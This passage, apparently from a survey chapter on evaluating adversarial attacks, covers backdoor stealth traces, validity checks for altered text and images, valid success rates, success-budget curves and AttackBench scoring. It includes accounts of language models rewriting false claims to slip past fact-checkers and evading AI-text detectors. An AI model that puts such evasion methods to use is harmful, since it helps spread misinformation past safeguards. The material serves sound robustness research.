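The model's owner may never see a triggered input but will probably test the model on ordinary data. Researchers therefore measure stealth partly by comparing clean accuracy with that of the same kind of model without a backdoor. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) report a clean accuracy of 73.3% for an unpoisoned network on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. After they poisoned 5% of the training data, clean accuracy was 72.9% with BadNets, which uses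 a patch, and 66.8% with WaNet, which warps the image. Both attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time, but an owner who knew what accuracy to expect would have reason to suspect the WaNet model. The 0.4-point drop for BadNets may be chance, since retraining the same attack on CIFAR-10 changed clean accuracy by up to almost half a point.

Clean accuracy can measure stealth when an attack might affect predictions on other inputs. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, study models that adjust themselves to each batch of inputs, so that malicious inputs can change the prediction for an untouched image in the same batch. They measure stealth by the accuracy lost on the other harmless images. In one test, a version of the attack designed to limit this loss lowered accuracy by about two points and produced the chosen label more than 75% of the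 time, compared with 92.8% for the ordinary version.

### Traces in inputs, features and parameters

A backdoored model can have normal clean accuracy and still contain evidence of tampering. In October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues compared the traces that ten backdoor attacks leave in three places. Their main analysis covers 76 versions of the ResNet18 network, which differ in attack, dataset and share of poisoned data.

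- Input measures compare an image with and without the trigger, using norms and the perceptual measures already described.
- Feature measures test whether the model represents triggered and clean inputs differently. One is the silhouette score, which is near 1 when the two groups are well separated and near 0 when they overlap.
- Parameter measures look for a backdoor concentrated in a few channels, the parts of the network that each respond to one kind of pattern. TAC measures how much a channel's response changes when the trigger appears, and UCLC is an upper bound on how strongly a channel can amplify a change.

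The researchers ranked the models within each dataset and averaged the percentiles for each attack, with 0 for the smallest trace and 1 for the largest. These are six of the ten attacks:

| Attack | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack (reduces the number of colour levels) | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DFBA (edits a trained model directly) | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| BadNets (patch) | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
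| Grond (optimised pattern) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Adap-Patch (several patches) | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus (optimised pattern) | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

BppAttack left the smallest trace in inputs, Adap-Patch in features and Grond in parameters. Some attackers could only poison data, while others controlled the training or edited the finished model, so the table does not rank the attacks by overall quality.

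Even within the input space, stealth depends on whether the observer checks the training data or the inputs to the deployed model. On CIFAR-10, the pattern that Narcissus adds to training images has an L2 norm of 3.4, while the trigger used on the deployed model has an L2 norm of 10.0, which makes it much easier to see.

### Where the measures disagree

Tajalli and colleagues then calculated how similarly the measures rank the 76 models. A negative rank correlation means that two measures tend to rank them in opposite orders:

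| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Input with input | 0.69 |
| Feature with feature | 0.61 |
| Parameter with parameter | 0.50 |
| Feature with parameter | 0.42 |
| Input with feature | −0.09 |
| Input with parameter | −0.28 |

A faint trigger is therefore not evidence that the attack leaves a small trace inside the model. The researchers also describe a trade-off between input and parameter traces, but the evidence for it is weaker. When they pooled the datasets and accounted for the similarity between models with the same attack, the 95% interval for the correlation between the two traces ran from −0.41 to 0.07, which includes zero.

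Measures of the same space can also conflict. DFBA had a TAC of 413 on CIFAR-10, where no other attack exceeded 15. But on TUP, a new measure that combines a channel's response to the trigger with its influence, DFBA scored 10.2, below BadNets at 16.2. DFBA uses a single channel in each layer, and TUP averages over all the channels in one layer, which dilutes that channel's contribution. UCLC rankings can also change with the random seed. When the researchers retrained four of the attacks with new seeds, the UCLC rankings were essentially unrelated from one seed to the next (an average correlation of −0.07), while the TUP rankings stayed the same.

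A backdoor can also look stealthy because it failed. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, BppAttack with 0.3% of the data poisoned had a success rate of 1% and the smallest TAC of any attack, because the model had barely learned the backdoor. Excluding every model with a success rate below 80% left 51 of the 76 and did not change which attack had the smallest trace in each space. Adap-Patch and Grond each had only one model left, so the researchers trained each of those models 14 more times. Adap-Patch still had smaller feature traces than all 28 comparison models on two of three measures, and so did Grond for parameter traces.

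The relation between success and stealth also differs between the input, feature and parameter spaces. In input space, BppAttack and DFBA had the smallest traces and success rates close to 100%. In feature space, the model with the smallest trace, an Adap-Patch model, had a success rate of only 41.6%. In parameter space, the two models with the smallest traces, both Grond models, had success rates of 76.6% and 92.9%.

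A defender may still detect a backdoor that leaves a small trace. Nearly all the measures require the trigger or the poisoned samples, which a real defender may not have, and only UCLC can be computed from the model's weights alone. Tajalli and colleagues also tested the attacks against ten existing defences. Attacks with smaller traces evaded detection better mainly when the defence examined the same space as the measure, and no measure predicted the results for all ten defences.

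## Checking that the altered input is still valid

Validity is separate from stealthiness. The stop sign with stickers is still a valid input, even though the stickers are easy to see. The film review is no longer valid because removing "not" changed its meaning, though a reader could easily miss the change.

*T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) attacked models that answer questions about a paragraph. In one example, the question was who ended a television series in 1989, and the paragraph named Jonathan Powell. The attack added a clumsy sentence to the end of the paragraph, "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", and the model changed its answer to "Donald Trump". Any reader would notice the added sentence, but it does not contradict the paragraph, so the correct answer is still Powell and the attack is valid.

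In an example from *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a fact-checking model correctly rejected the claim that the film *Reign Over Me* dates from 2010. A language model then rewrote the claim to get it past the fact-checker. The rewrite was fluent and the fact-checker no longer rejected it, which normally counts as a successful attack. But the rewrite gave the correct year, 2007, so it no longer made the false claim the attacker wanted to spread.

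### The valid success rate

The *valid success rate* counts only the successes that pass a validity check, and divides them by all attacked inputs:

valid success rate = #(the attack succeeds and the altered input is valid) / #(attacked inputs)

Suppose three attacks each alter the same 1,000 inputs, all of which the model had classified correctly:

| | Attack E | Attack F | Attack G |
|---|---|---|---|
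| Successes | 900 | 500 | 20 |
| Valid successes | 300 | 450 | 20 |
| Success rate | 90% | 50% | 2% |
| Valid share of successes | 33% | 90% | 100% |
| Valid success rate | 30% | 45% | 2% |

Attack E has the highest success rate, but F produces the most valid successes. G has the highest share of successes that are valid, but that measure excludes failed attempts.

Checking every success by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers usually rate a sample. If people judge 40 of 100 randomly chosen successes valid and the attack succeeds 90% of the time, the estimated valid success rate is 0.4 × 90% = 36%. Sampling error alone gives this estimate a range of roughly 27% to 45%.

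Checking validity only after the attack has finished tends to underestimate what an attacker could do. Most attacks stop at the first altered input that fools the model. If that input is invalid, the attempt counts as a failure, even though a longer search might have found a valid one. An attack can avoid this by checking validity at every step, but the check then has to be automatic, and it will accept invalid inputs if it is too loose or reject valid ones if it is too strict.

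### Four constraints on altered text

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sets out four constraints that an attack on text may have to meet and illustrates them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it requires | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "summer's" becomes "winter's" |
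| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
| Overlap | Most of the characters or words stay the same | Heavy misspelling of several words |
| Non-suspicion | The text does not look altered | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

Semantics is mainly a matter of validity and non-suspicion a matter of stealth.

Morris and colleagues tested two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier's output changes. TextFooler, for example, changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Human judges rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues require an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

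The attacks did little better on the other constraints. According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's altered texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals. Judges shown a mix of real and altered film reviews told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues next built a stricter version of TextFooler, called TFAdjusted. It kept the same search but raised the minimum similarity between each replacement word and the original word from 0.5 to 0.9. The whole text also had to have a similarity of at least 0.98 to the original, as measured by a *sentence encoder*, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. The researchers chose both thresholds from human ratings and used the grammar checker to block new errors.

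| Dataset | Meaning rating, before and after | Success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0%, 13.9% |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2%, 5.3% |
| MR (one-sentence film reviews) | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6%, 10.6% |

The success rate fell sharply on all three datasets, and the Yelp texts still narrowly missed the required rating. The threshold for individual words had the largest effect. Without it, the success rate on IMDB returned to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% without the sentence threshold and 15.0% without the grammar checker.

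The new thresholds raise the average quality, but they presumably also reject some replacements that people would have accepted, so more than 13.9% of TextFooler's attacks on IMDB may have been valid.

### Better search or looser rules

TextFooler's developers had reported higher success rates than GeneticAttack's, but their attack also had looser constraints. To separate the two effects, Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same constraints on 1,000 reviews from MR:

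| Constraints | TextFooler's search | GeneticAttack's search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1%, 77 queries | 95.0%, 3,226 queries |
| TFAdjusted's | 10.6%, 27 queries | 12.0%, 4,432 queries |

GeneticAttack's search did better than TextFooler's both times, although it was supposed to be the weaker one. TextFooler's apparent lead therefore came from its looser constraints. But GeneticAttack needed over 40 times as many queries, so TextFooler could well be the better choice for an attacker who can make only a limited number of them.

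It is unclear how much better the genetic search is. Elsewhere in the same study, TextFooler's success rate on MR against the same kind of model is 86.6% instead of 91.1%. This unexplained 4.5-point difference is larger than the 3.9-point difference between the two searches.

### Keeping the meaning or keeping the label

A classifier is wrong whenever its answer differs from the true label, even if the alteration changed other parts of the text's meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) therefore tested whether altered film reviews kept their positive or negative sentiment.

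They asked 43 online workers to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing single words in IMDB reviews, while preserving the meaning and grammar. The workers saw the classifier's response after each attempt. The researchers then ran four automated attacks on the same 170 reviews, and a separate group of people rated the results. The last column of the table multiplies the first two, which gives an approximate valid success rate:

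| Attack | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| Genetic (a faster version of GeneticAttack) | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% |

The workers succeeded more often than Genetic and BAE, but all four automated attacks had a higher valid success rate than the workers. This is surprising, because people should be good at preserving meaning. The workers needed far fewer queries, averaging 10.9 among successes that kept the sentiment, compared with 515 for TextFooler and about 141,000 for SememePSO. The workers' figure excludes the queries that the researchers used to highlight the most influential words for them. In most comparisons, the human and automated edits did not differ significantly in how natural they sounded.

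TextFooler's 92% and TFAdjusted's 13.9% on the same kind of review differ so much because the two studies asked different questions. In one negative review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies". This reverses the phrase's meaning, but raters still found the review very negative because the rest was intact. Morris and colleagues would reject the edit, while Mozes and colleagues count it as valid.

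When measuring a sentiment classifier's errors, it is better to check that the altered input keeps its correct label than that it keeps its meaning. Preserving the meaning is only a way to keep the label the same, and it does not always work. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes modern from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label. However, the meaning matters more than the label for an attacker who wants to get a particular message past a filter.

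### Why similarity scores miss reversed meanings

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, traced part of the problem to the sentence encoders that attacks use to check validity. The popular Universal Sentence Encoder gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90. Such encoders learn largely by predicting text from its context, and opposites tend to appear in the same contexts.

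They asked five people whether original and altered texts had similar meanings, and used the answers to estimate what they call the "real" attack success rate. This is a valid success rate in which validity means similar meaning. They compared TextFooler with the Universal Sentence Encoder as its check and TextFooler with their own encoder, SPE, rating 100 examples for each figure:

| Dataset | Check | Success rate | Valid success rate |
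|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (the same film reviews as MR) | Universal Sentence Encoder | 96.4% | 41.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | SPE | 89.0% | 61.4% |
| Yelp | Universal Sentence Encoder | 90.5% | 7.2% |
| Yelp | SPE | 87.4% | 36.7% |

The Universal Sentence Encoder gives a higher success rate than SPE on both datasets, but SPE gives a higher valid success rate. SPE combines seven classifiers trained on labelled text, including film and Yelp reviews, so it may do worse on unfamiliar subjects. It also gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so tasty" a similarity of 0.95, which suggests that it detects sentiment better than meaning.

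The 41.5% for film reviews is well above the 10.6% that Morris and colleagues found with tightened thresholds. Those thresholds probably did reject many valid examples, but Herel and colleagues also used an easier test, in which raters judged whether the meaning was "similar" and ignored grammatical errors. Morris and colleagues had warned against asking whether sentences are "similar", because people may say yes when the sentences differ by only a few words.

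### Validity since 2025

Language models can now rewrite whole sentences instead of swapping single words, so an altered text may read well and still be invalid. Cen and colleagues tested this with 400 false claims and two fact-checking models, built on Gemma-7B and BERT. The language models GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B rewrote every claim in five ways.

Their automatic check breaks the original claim into small facts, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any details that affect whether it is true, such as a date. A second model then tests whether each fact still follows from the rewrite. The rewrite may add information, but it must keep every original fact. These are some of the results, calculated over claims that the fact-checker had correctly rejected:

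| Type of rewrite | Rewriter | Fact-checker | Success rate | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out details | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | 78.40% | 0.27% |
| Leaves out details | GPT-4.1 | Gemma-7B | 41.07% | 2.13% |
| Makes the claim more complex | Mistral-7B | BERT | 90.03% | 15.11% |
| Makes the claim more complex | GPT-4.1 | BERT | 57.10% | 51.66% |
| Adds unsupported details | GPT-4.1 | BERT | 11.18% | 11.18% |

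The 0.27% is one claim out of 375. This type of rewrite removes factual details on purpose, so its near-total failure is not surprising. The results for complex rewrites matter more for comparing attacks. On those, Mistral-7B leads by 33 points on ordinary success, but GPT-4.1 leads by almost 37 points on valid success.

Ordinary quality filters would not have revealed this. Requiring a minimum sentence similarity lowered the success rate for GPT-4.1 only from 41.07% to 40.27%, although the valid success rate was 2.13%. A fluency filter lowered the success rate for Mistral-7B only from 90.03% to 89.43%.

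The check agreed with human judgments on 87.5% of 400 audited rewrites. It was somewhat lenient. People judged about one in five of the rewrites it accepted to be invalid, so the valid success rates are probably a little too high overall. Agreement fell to 69.5% when Cen and colleagues judged each claim as a whole instead of breaking it into facts.

GPT-4.1 repaired 40 invalid rewrites that had fooled a fact-checker. All 40 then passed the validity check, but only nine still fooled the fact-checker. Most of the original rewrites had apparently worked because they changed the claim.

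Human ratings of recent word-replacement attacks are no better than the ratings from 2020. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), evaluators judged that only 7% of the attack's sampled texts kept their original meaning, while 63% had changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. These results may be worse than average because all the texts came from one fact-checking dataset and 96% were attacks on a model specially trained to resist such attacks.

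*LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to rate whether text altered by five word-replacement attacks kept its original meaning. On film reviews, the attacks scored between 61% and 66% on this measure, while GPT-4o classified 91.5% of the unaltered reviews correctly. The new attack scored highest, but by only 0.1 points.

Rewrites by stronger language models do better. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) studied 36 ways of rewriting text to evade detectors of AI writing. Three people checked 300 examples and found at least 92% fluent and faithful to the topic. This requirement is weaker than preserving every fact, since a rewrite could meet it while changing a date. Still, this result and GPT-4.1's 51.66% suggest that the low valid success rates from 2020 do not apply to all attacks on text. Those low rates are well supported for automatic word replacement. When a capable model rewrites the text, the validity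 check removes anywhere from none to nearly all of the successes, depending on the model's instructions.

Research practice has changed less than the attacks have. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests a new defence with TextFooler and two other attacks from 2018 and 2019, which it describes as preserving meaning. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) still measures meaning with the Universal Sentence Encoder. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bengali text, also relies on an automatic similarity threshold but acknowledges that people still need to confirm that successful attacks preserve meaning.

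Human raters can disagree about whether an altered input keeps its meaning. In *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), raters agreed perfectly on whether rewritten claims were coherent, but their agreement on whether the meaning was the same was only 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A difference of a few points between two valid success rates may therefore depend on who did the rating. Language models used as raters also make errors, which vary with the task. He, Leng and McKay (2025) showed in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* that a model's ratings were equivalent to a person's for films, but they could not show this for political claims.

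### When a small change alters what an image shows

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tested the assumption that a change within the perturbation budget doesn't alter an image's true class. Its *invariance-based* examples reverse the usual attack by changing what people see in the image without changing the model's prediction.

One of the models tested had a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST, meaning it was mathematically proven to keep the correct original label for 87% of test images under any change within the budget. The L-infinity budget was 0.4, so each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is enough to turn a black pixel into 0.4 and a white one into 0.6, which almost erases the difference between ink and background.

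Within that budget, the researchers altered digits so that people would read them differently. The model's labels matched people's on only 63% of the automatically altered images and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof correctly guaranteed that the model would keep its answer, even when the digit had changed. Ordinary robust accuracy would count these unchanged answers as correct.

MNIST budgets are unusually large, but Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, also found invalid images on CIFAR-10 at the much smaller budget of 8/255. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 then tried to classify those altered images.

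An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original class, or if one chose it with high confidence. For 39% of the 727 invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong class that the model predicted. The rest showed no clear object.

Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371/9,273). Counting them as failed attacks, as the valid success rate does, would raise it to 80.98%. The second method is better for comparing attacks because it divides by the same number of images for every attack.

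Neither figure is exact. No one checked the 7,371 images the model got right, and some of those may also have changed class. The model's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so about 632 of its 2,629 errors were on images it already misclassified without an attack. Some of the 727 may have been hard to recognise from the start. The panel was also small, with three researchers and a language model.

The problem probably matters most for strong defences. An attack can fool an ordinary classifier with a faint pattern that people ignore, but it may have to change the image's visible features to fool a robust one. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports two such cases at 8/255, in which a lecture audience agreed with the model that an altered house was a road and that an altered sea was a mountain. This evidence is anecdotal,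 since Fort showed two images and offered the audience a limited choice of classes.

A coding error can also let altered images exceed an attack's limit, as Fort found. Another team had reported reducing the accuracy of a defence that Fort co-designed to nearly zero. Their code limited the change in each round of the attack to 8/255, but measured it from the previous round's image instead of the original, so the total change could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds. Comparing each final image with its original would have caught the error, which the team acknowledged. With the limit enforced, Fort measured an accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, although this was for a stronger version of the defence.

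### Rules for tables and programs

To be valid, an altered row in a table must first be feasible, meaning that it could exist. Suppose a loan application lists an income of 40,000, debts of 20,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of 0.5. An attack that treats the three numbers as independent might lower the ratio to 0.4 and leave the other two unchanged. The change is small, but the row is infeasible because that income and those debts always give a ratio of 0.5.

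A feasibility check needs rules specific to each dataset. Ages and prices have limits, and the number of bank accounts has to be a whole number. Housing status has to take exactly one value, such as "renter" or "homeowner", even though the model may represent it as several numbers that an attack can change separately. Totals and ratios have to match the entries they are calculated from. An applicant can't change some entries, such as past defaults.

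Researchers can enforce these rules during the search or repair the row afterwards. If they repair it, they have to run the model again, because an attack may succeed with 2.6 bank accounts and fail once the number is rounded to 3. An attack that succeeds only because of an impossible value should count as a failure.

Measures of stealth cannot replace these rules, because how unusual a row looks does not determine whether it is possible. A feasible change may also alter the correct label. If an applicant pays off a debt, the loan may become safer, and a model that then approves it has made no mistake. If the applicant only hides the debt, the risk is unchanged and approval is an error.

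An altered program must still run and do its original job. Many attacks on malware detectors work on a summary of the program, such as a list of the functions it calls. After finding a summary that fools the detector, the attacker still has to build a working program that produces it. Removing a function call to match the new summary may remove the action that made the program harmful.

Adding material is usually safer than deleting it. Instructions that never run, like those Capozzi and colleagues added, do not change the program's behaviour if they are inserted correctly. Even so, researchers should run the original and altered programs in an isolated environment and compare what they do. Such tests can miss differences that appear only under rare conditions, and no method can determine for every pair of programs whether they behave identically.

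### Constraints depend on the attacker

Some attackers do not need natural-looking inputs. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who distributes illegal PDFs. The readers know the file has been altered to get past a filter, and they do not mind as long as they can still read the content. Requiring good grammar or an innocent appearance would rule out attacks that work in practice.

Different attackers therefore need different constraints:

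| Attacker's aim | What the altered input must keep | What may not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Get a plagiarised paper past a checker | Meaning, grammar and a natural style | How many words change |
| Distribute an illegal PDF | The content readers want | Whether readers notice the change |
| Get a false claim past a fact-checker | The false claim, in a believable form | Closeness to the original wording |
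| Get malware past a scanner | The harmful behaviour | How the file looks to a person |

This is a good argument against applying all four of Morris and colleagues' constraints to every attack on text. It also means TFAdjusted's low success rates do not show that a filter is safe from people willing to send clumsy text. But researchers should choose the constraints before they see the results and apply the same ones to every attack they compare. Otherwise they can make an attack look better by relaxing its constraints.

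An altered input must still be valid even if it doesn't need to look natural. An insult with odd spelling is still an insult, and a filter that misses it has failed. But the 30% of BeamAttack's sampled texts that evaluators found nonsensical are not valid, because they no longer convey a claim that anyone could believe.

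## Weighing success against the size of the change

Most papers report an attack's success rate at a single perturbation budget. That can mislead, because two attacks may rank one way at a small budget and the other way at a large one, as in these invented results:

| L-infinity budget | Attack H | Attack J |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 45% | 25% |
| 8/255 | 60% | 55% |
| 12/255 | 66% | 85% |
| 16/255 | 70% | 95% |

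Testing only at 4/255 would show H leading by 20 points, and testing only at 16/255 would show J leading by 25. Both results would be correct, because H is better at finding small changes and J makes better use of a large budget. Their curves cross at about 9/255. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that, for this reason, conclusions from one budget may not hold at others.

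Real attacks behave this way too. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues built 576 white-box attacks by recombining the parts of well-known ones. They tested the attacks on seven datasets and found that none was the best at every budget.

A badly chosen budget can also hide differences between attacks. In *SDM* (2026), PGD's success rate against one defended model rose from 31.5% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255 to 99.4% at 24/255. At the largest budget, no attack could have beaten PGD by more than 0.6 percentage points. *SDM* reports that its own attack had the highest success rate at all six budgets tested, which is much stronger evidence than a lead at one budget.

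The useful range of budgets depends on the model. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* uses L1 budgets of 10 and 20 for ordinary ImageNet models but 20 and 255 for a robust one, so that success is neither negligible nor almost certain. It compares attacks separately for each model.

### How to draw a success-budget curve

A success-budget curve plots the success rate against the budget allowed. It is easy to draw for a minimum-norm attack:

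1. Run the attack once on every test input.
2. Record the size of the smallest successful change, d. For an untargeted attack, record 0 if the model already gets the input wrong. Record infinity if the attack fails.
3. For each budget ε, count the inputs with d ≤ ε and divide by the number of inputs.

success rate at ε = #(d ≤ ε) / N

Suppose the recorded sizes for ten images, in units of 1/255, are 0, 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 9, 14, 20 and infinity. The success rate is 40% at 4/255, 60% at 8/255 and 80% at 16/255. One run of the attack gives the whole curve. A curve for only the images the model originally classified correctly leaves out the image with size 0, and the rates become 33%, 56% and 78%.

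For a targeted attack, d is the smallest change that produces the chosen label. The same method works with other measures of size, including perceptual ones.

A fixed-budget attack needs more work because each run tests only one budget. The simple method is to run it again for every point on the curve. To reduce the computation, Carlini and colleagues suggest searching for the smallest budget that works on each input. Cinà and colleagues do this in *AttackBench* with ten runs per image. Under L-infinity, they start at 1/255, double the budget after a failure and halve it after a success. Once they have one budget that fails and a larger one that works, they repeatedly test the midpoint between them.

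Suppose the attack works on an image at any budget above 5.3/255. In units of 1/255, it fails at 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds at 8. The search then tries 6 (success), 5 (failure), 5.5 (success), 5.25 (failure), 5.375 (success) and 5.3125 (success). After these ten runs, the recorded size is 5.3125/255. Researchers can then count the sizes recorded for all the images as they would for a minimum-norm attack.

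This search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger budget. Any adversarial example that fits within 5/255 also fits within 8/255, but an imperfect attack can still succeed at 5/255 and fail at 8/255. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat any drop in success rate as the budget grows as a sign that the attack is probably flawed.

### Comparing attacks that have no limit

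An untargeted attack with no limit on the change should eventually succeed on every input, so Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing unlimited attacks by distortion (the size of the change they need) rather than success rate. A success rate below 100% probably means the attack was applied incorrectly. They suggest extending the curve of success rate against distortion until it reaches 100%.

The right-hand end of the curve can be used to check the attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity change of 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey square. The model must give all these squares the same label, so with ten equally common classes it will be wrong at least 90% of the time. A success rate of only 60% at that size therefore means that the attack is faulty, not that the model is robust.

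Carlini and colleagues suggest reporting the mean or median distortion when a single number is needed. The median is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the inputs, so it gives only one point on the curve. They also accept counting any change above a stated threshold as a failure, but this has the same problems as using a single budget.

### Averages that leave out the failures

As some of Carlini and Wagner's results showed, a mean taken over successes alone can make a weak attack look stealthy. Suppose two attacks each try the same 200 inputs, half of them easy and half hard:

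| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Change needed on the 100 easy inputs | 2 | 1.5 |
| Change needed on the 100 hard inputs | fails | 4 |
| Success rate | 50% | 100% |
| Mean change over successes | 2 | 2.75 |

B makes smaller changes than A on every input where both succeed. But B's mean change is larger because it includes the hard inputs where only B succeeds. Reporting only the mean change would therefore make A look like the stealthier attack.

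The average change over only the inputs on which both attacks succeeded is 2 for A and 1.5 for B. This comparison is fair, but it describes only the easy inputs and becomes unreliable if the attacks share few successes. The curves use all 200 inputs. If every input in a group needs exactly the change shown, B's success rate is at least as high as A's at every budget. B reaches 50% at a budget of 1.5 and A reaches it at 2. At a budget of 4, B reaches 100% while A is still at 50%.

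### AttackBench and its optimality measure

*AttackBench*, which Cinà and colleagues released in 2024 and published at the AAAI conference in 2025, turns the whole curve into a score. They ran the 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, both ordinary and defended. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images, and gave every attack the same limit on passes through the model. The benchmark saves the best adversarial example from each run, because many implementations return the last one they tried even if an earlier one changed the image less.

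The researchers plot robust accuracy against the budget, which is the success-budget curve over all inputs turned upside down. A stronger attack makes robust accuracy fall sooner and so leaves a smaller area under the curve. They then construct an ideal attack by taking, for each image, the smallest change that any of the tested attacks found. The *optimality* of an attack is:

optimality = (ρε₀ − R) / (ρε₀ − R\*)

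Here ρ is the model's clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the ideal attack reduces robust accuracy to zero. R is the area under the tested attack's curve between 0 and ε₀, and R\* is the same area for the ideal attack. The score is 1 if the attack matches the ideal on every image and 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀. Cinà and colleagues average the score over the models and rank attacks separately for each norm.

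Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and two attacks need these changes to fool it:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack K | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.75 | 83% |
| Attack L | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 67% |
| Ideal attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 100% |

The ideal attack fools the model on every image at a budget of 4, so ε₀ is 4. When the model starts with every image right, the area is the mean change, with changes above ε₀ counted as ε₀. K's area is (1 + 3 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.75, and its score is (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5) = 83%. An outright failure on image 4 would also have counted as 4. Counting failures this way avoids the problem with averages over successes. In the earlier example, B would score 100% and A 80%.

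A weakness of this measure is that the hardest image determines ε₀, which can change the ranking. If we add a fifth image on which both attacks need a change of 100, K's score rises to 99.2% and L's to 99.5%. L now leads, even though the attacks tied on the new image, because K's change of 6 on image 4 previously counted as 4 and now counts in full. A few very hard images can therefore bring all the scores close to 100% and reorder attacks with similar scores. The scores also depend on which attacks are in the pool, since adding a better attack lowers the scores of the others.

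These were the highest-ranked attacks:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| L2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| L-infinity | APGD (targeted search), 97.6% | APGD (targeted search), 99.2% |

The targeted searches still count any wrong label as a success, so *AttackBench* has no ranking for attacks that must produce a chosen label.

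On CIFAR-10, σ-zero beat the second-best L0 attack by 13 points, while the top two L-infinity attacks were only 0.1 points apart. Members of the team had helped develop σ-zero, DDN and AdvLib, the library that supplied many of the top implementations, so an outside replication would be useful, and the public code makes one possible. The researchers mostly used each implementation's default settings, so expert tuning could change the ranking.

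The results for L2 on CIFAR-10 show how little an unlimited success rate reveals:

| Attack and source | Success with no limit | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| DDN (AdvLib, Foolbox) | 100% | 92.9% |
| DeepFool (Foolbox) | 98.6% | 40.6% |
| BIM, an iterative attack (ART) | 95.7% | 22.6% |
| BB, a minimum-norm attack (Foolbox) | 38.3% | 30.9% |

DeepFool succeeded almost as often as DDN but scored less than half as high, because it needed much larger changes. BB scored higher than BIM even though it failed on most images.

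Cinà and colleagues report five programming errors but describe only three. The original code for BB crashes unless its starting points fool the model on every image. DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library fails if an image's label equals the number of classes. The L0 version of the attack FMN in Foolbox crashes at the step that brings a change back within its limit.

Default settings can do more damage than a crash because the attack still runs and the problem is harder to notice, as with the library version of APGD that made too many random starts. The original code can also perform worse than a library version. On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 36.2% under L2 and 39.1% under L-infinity, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9% and 97%. The two versions use different loss functions by default, which may explain the gap.

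### Spreading one query budget over several attacks

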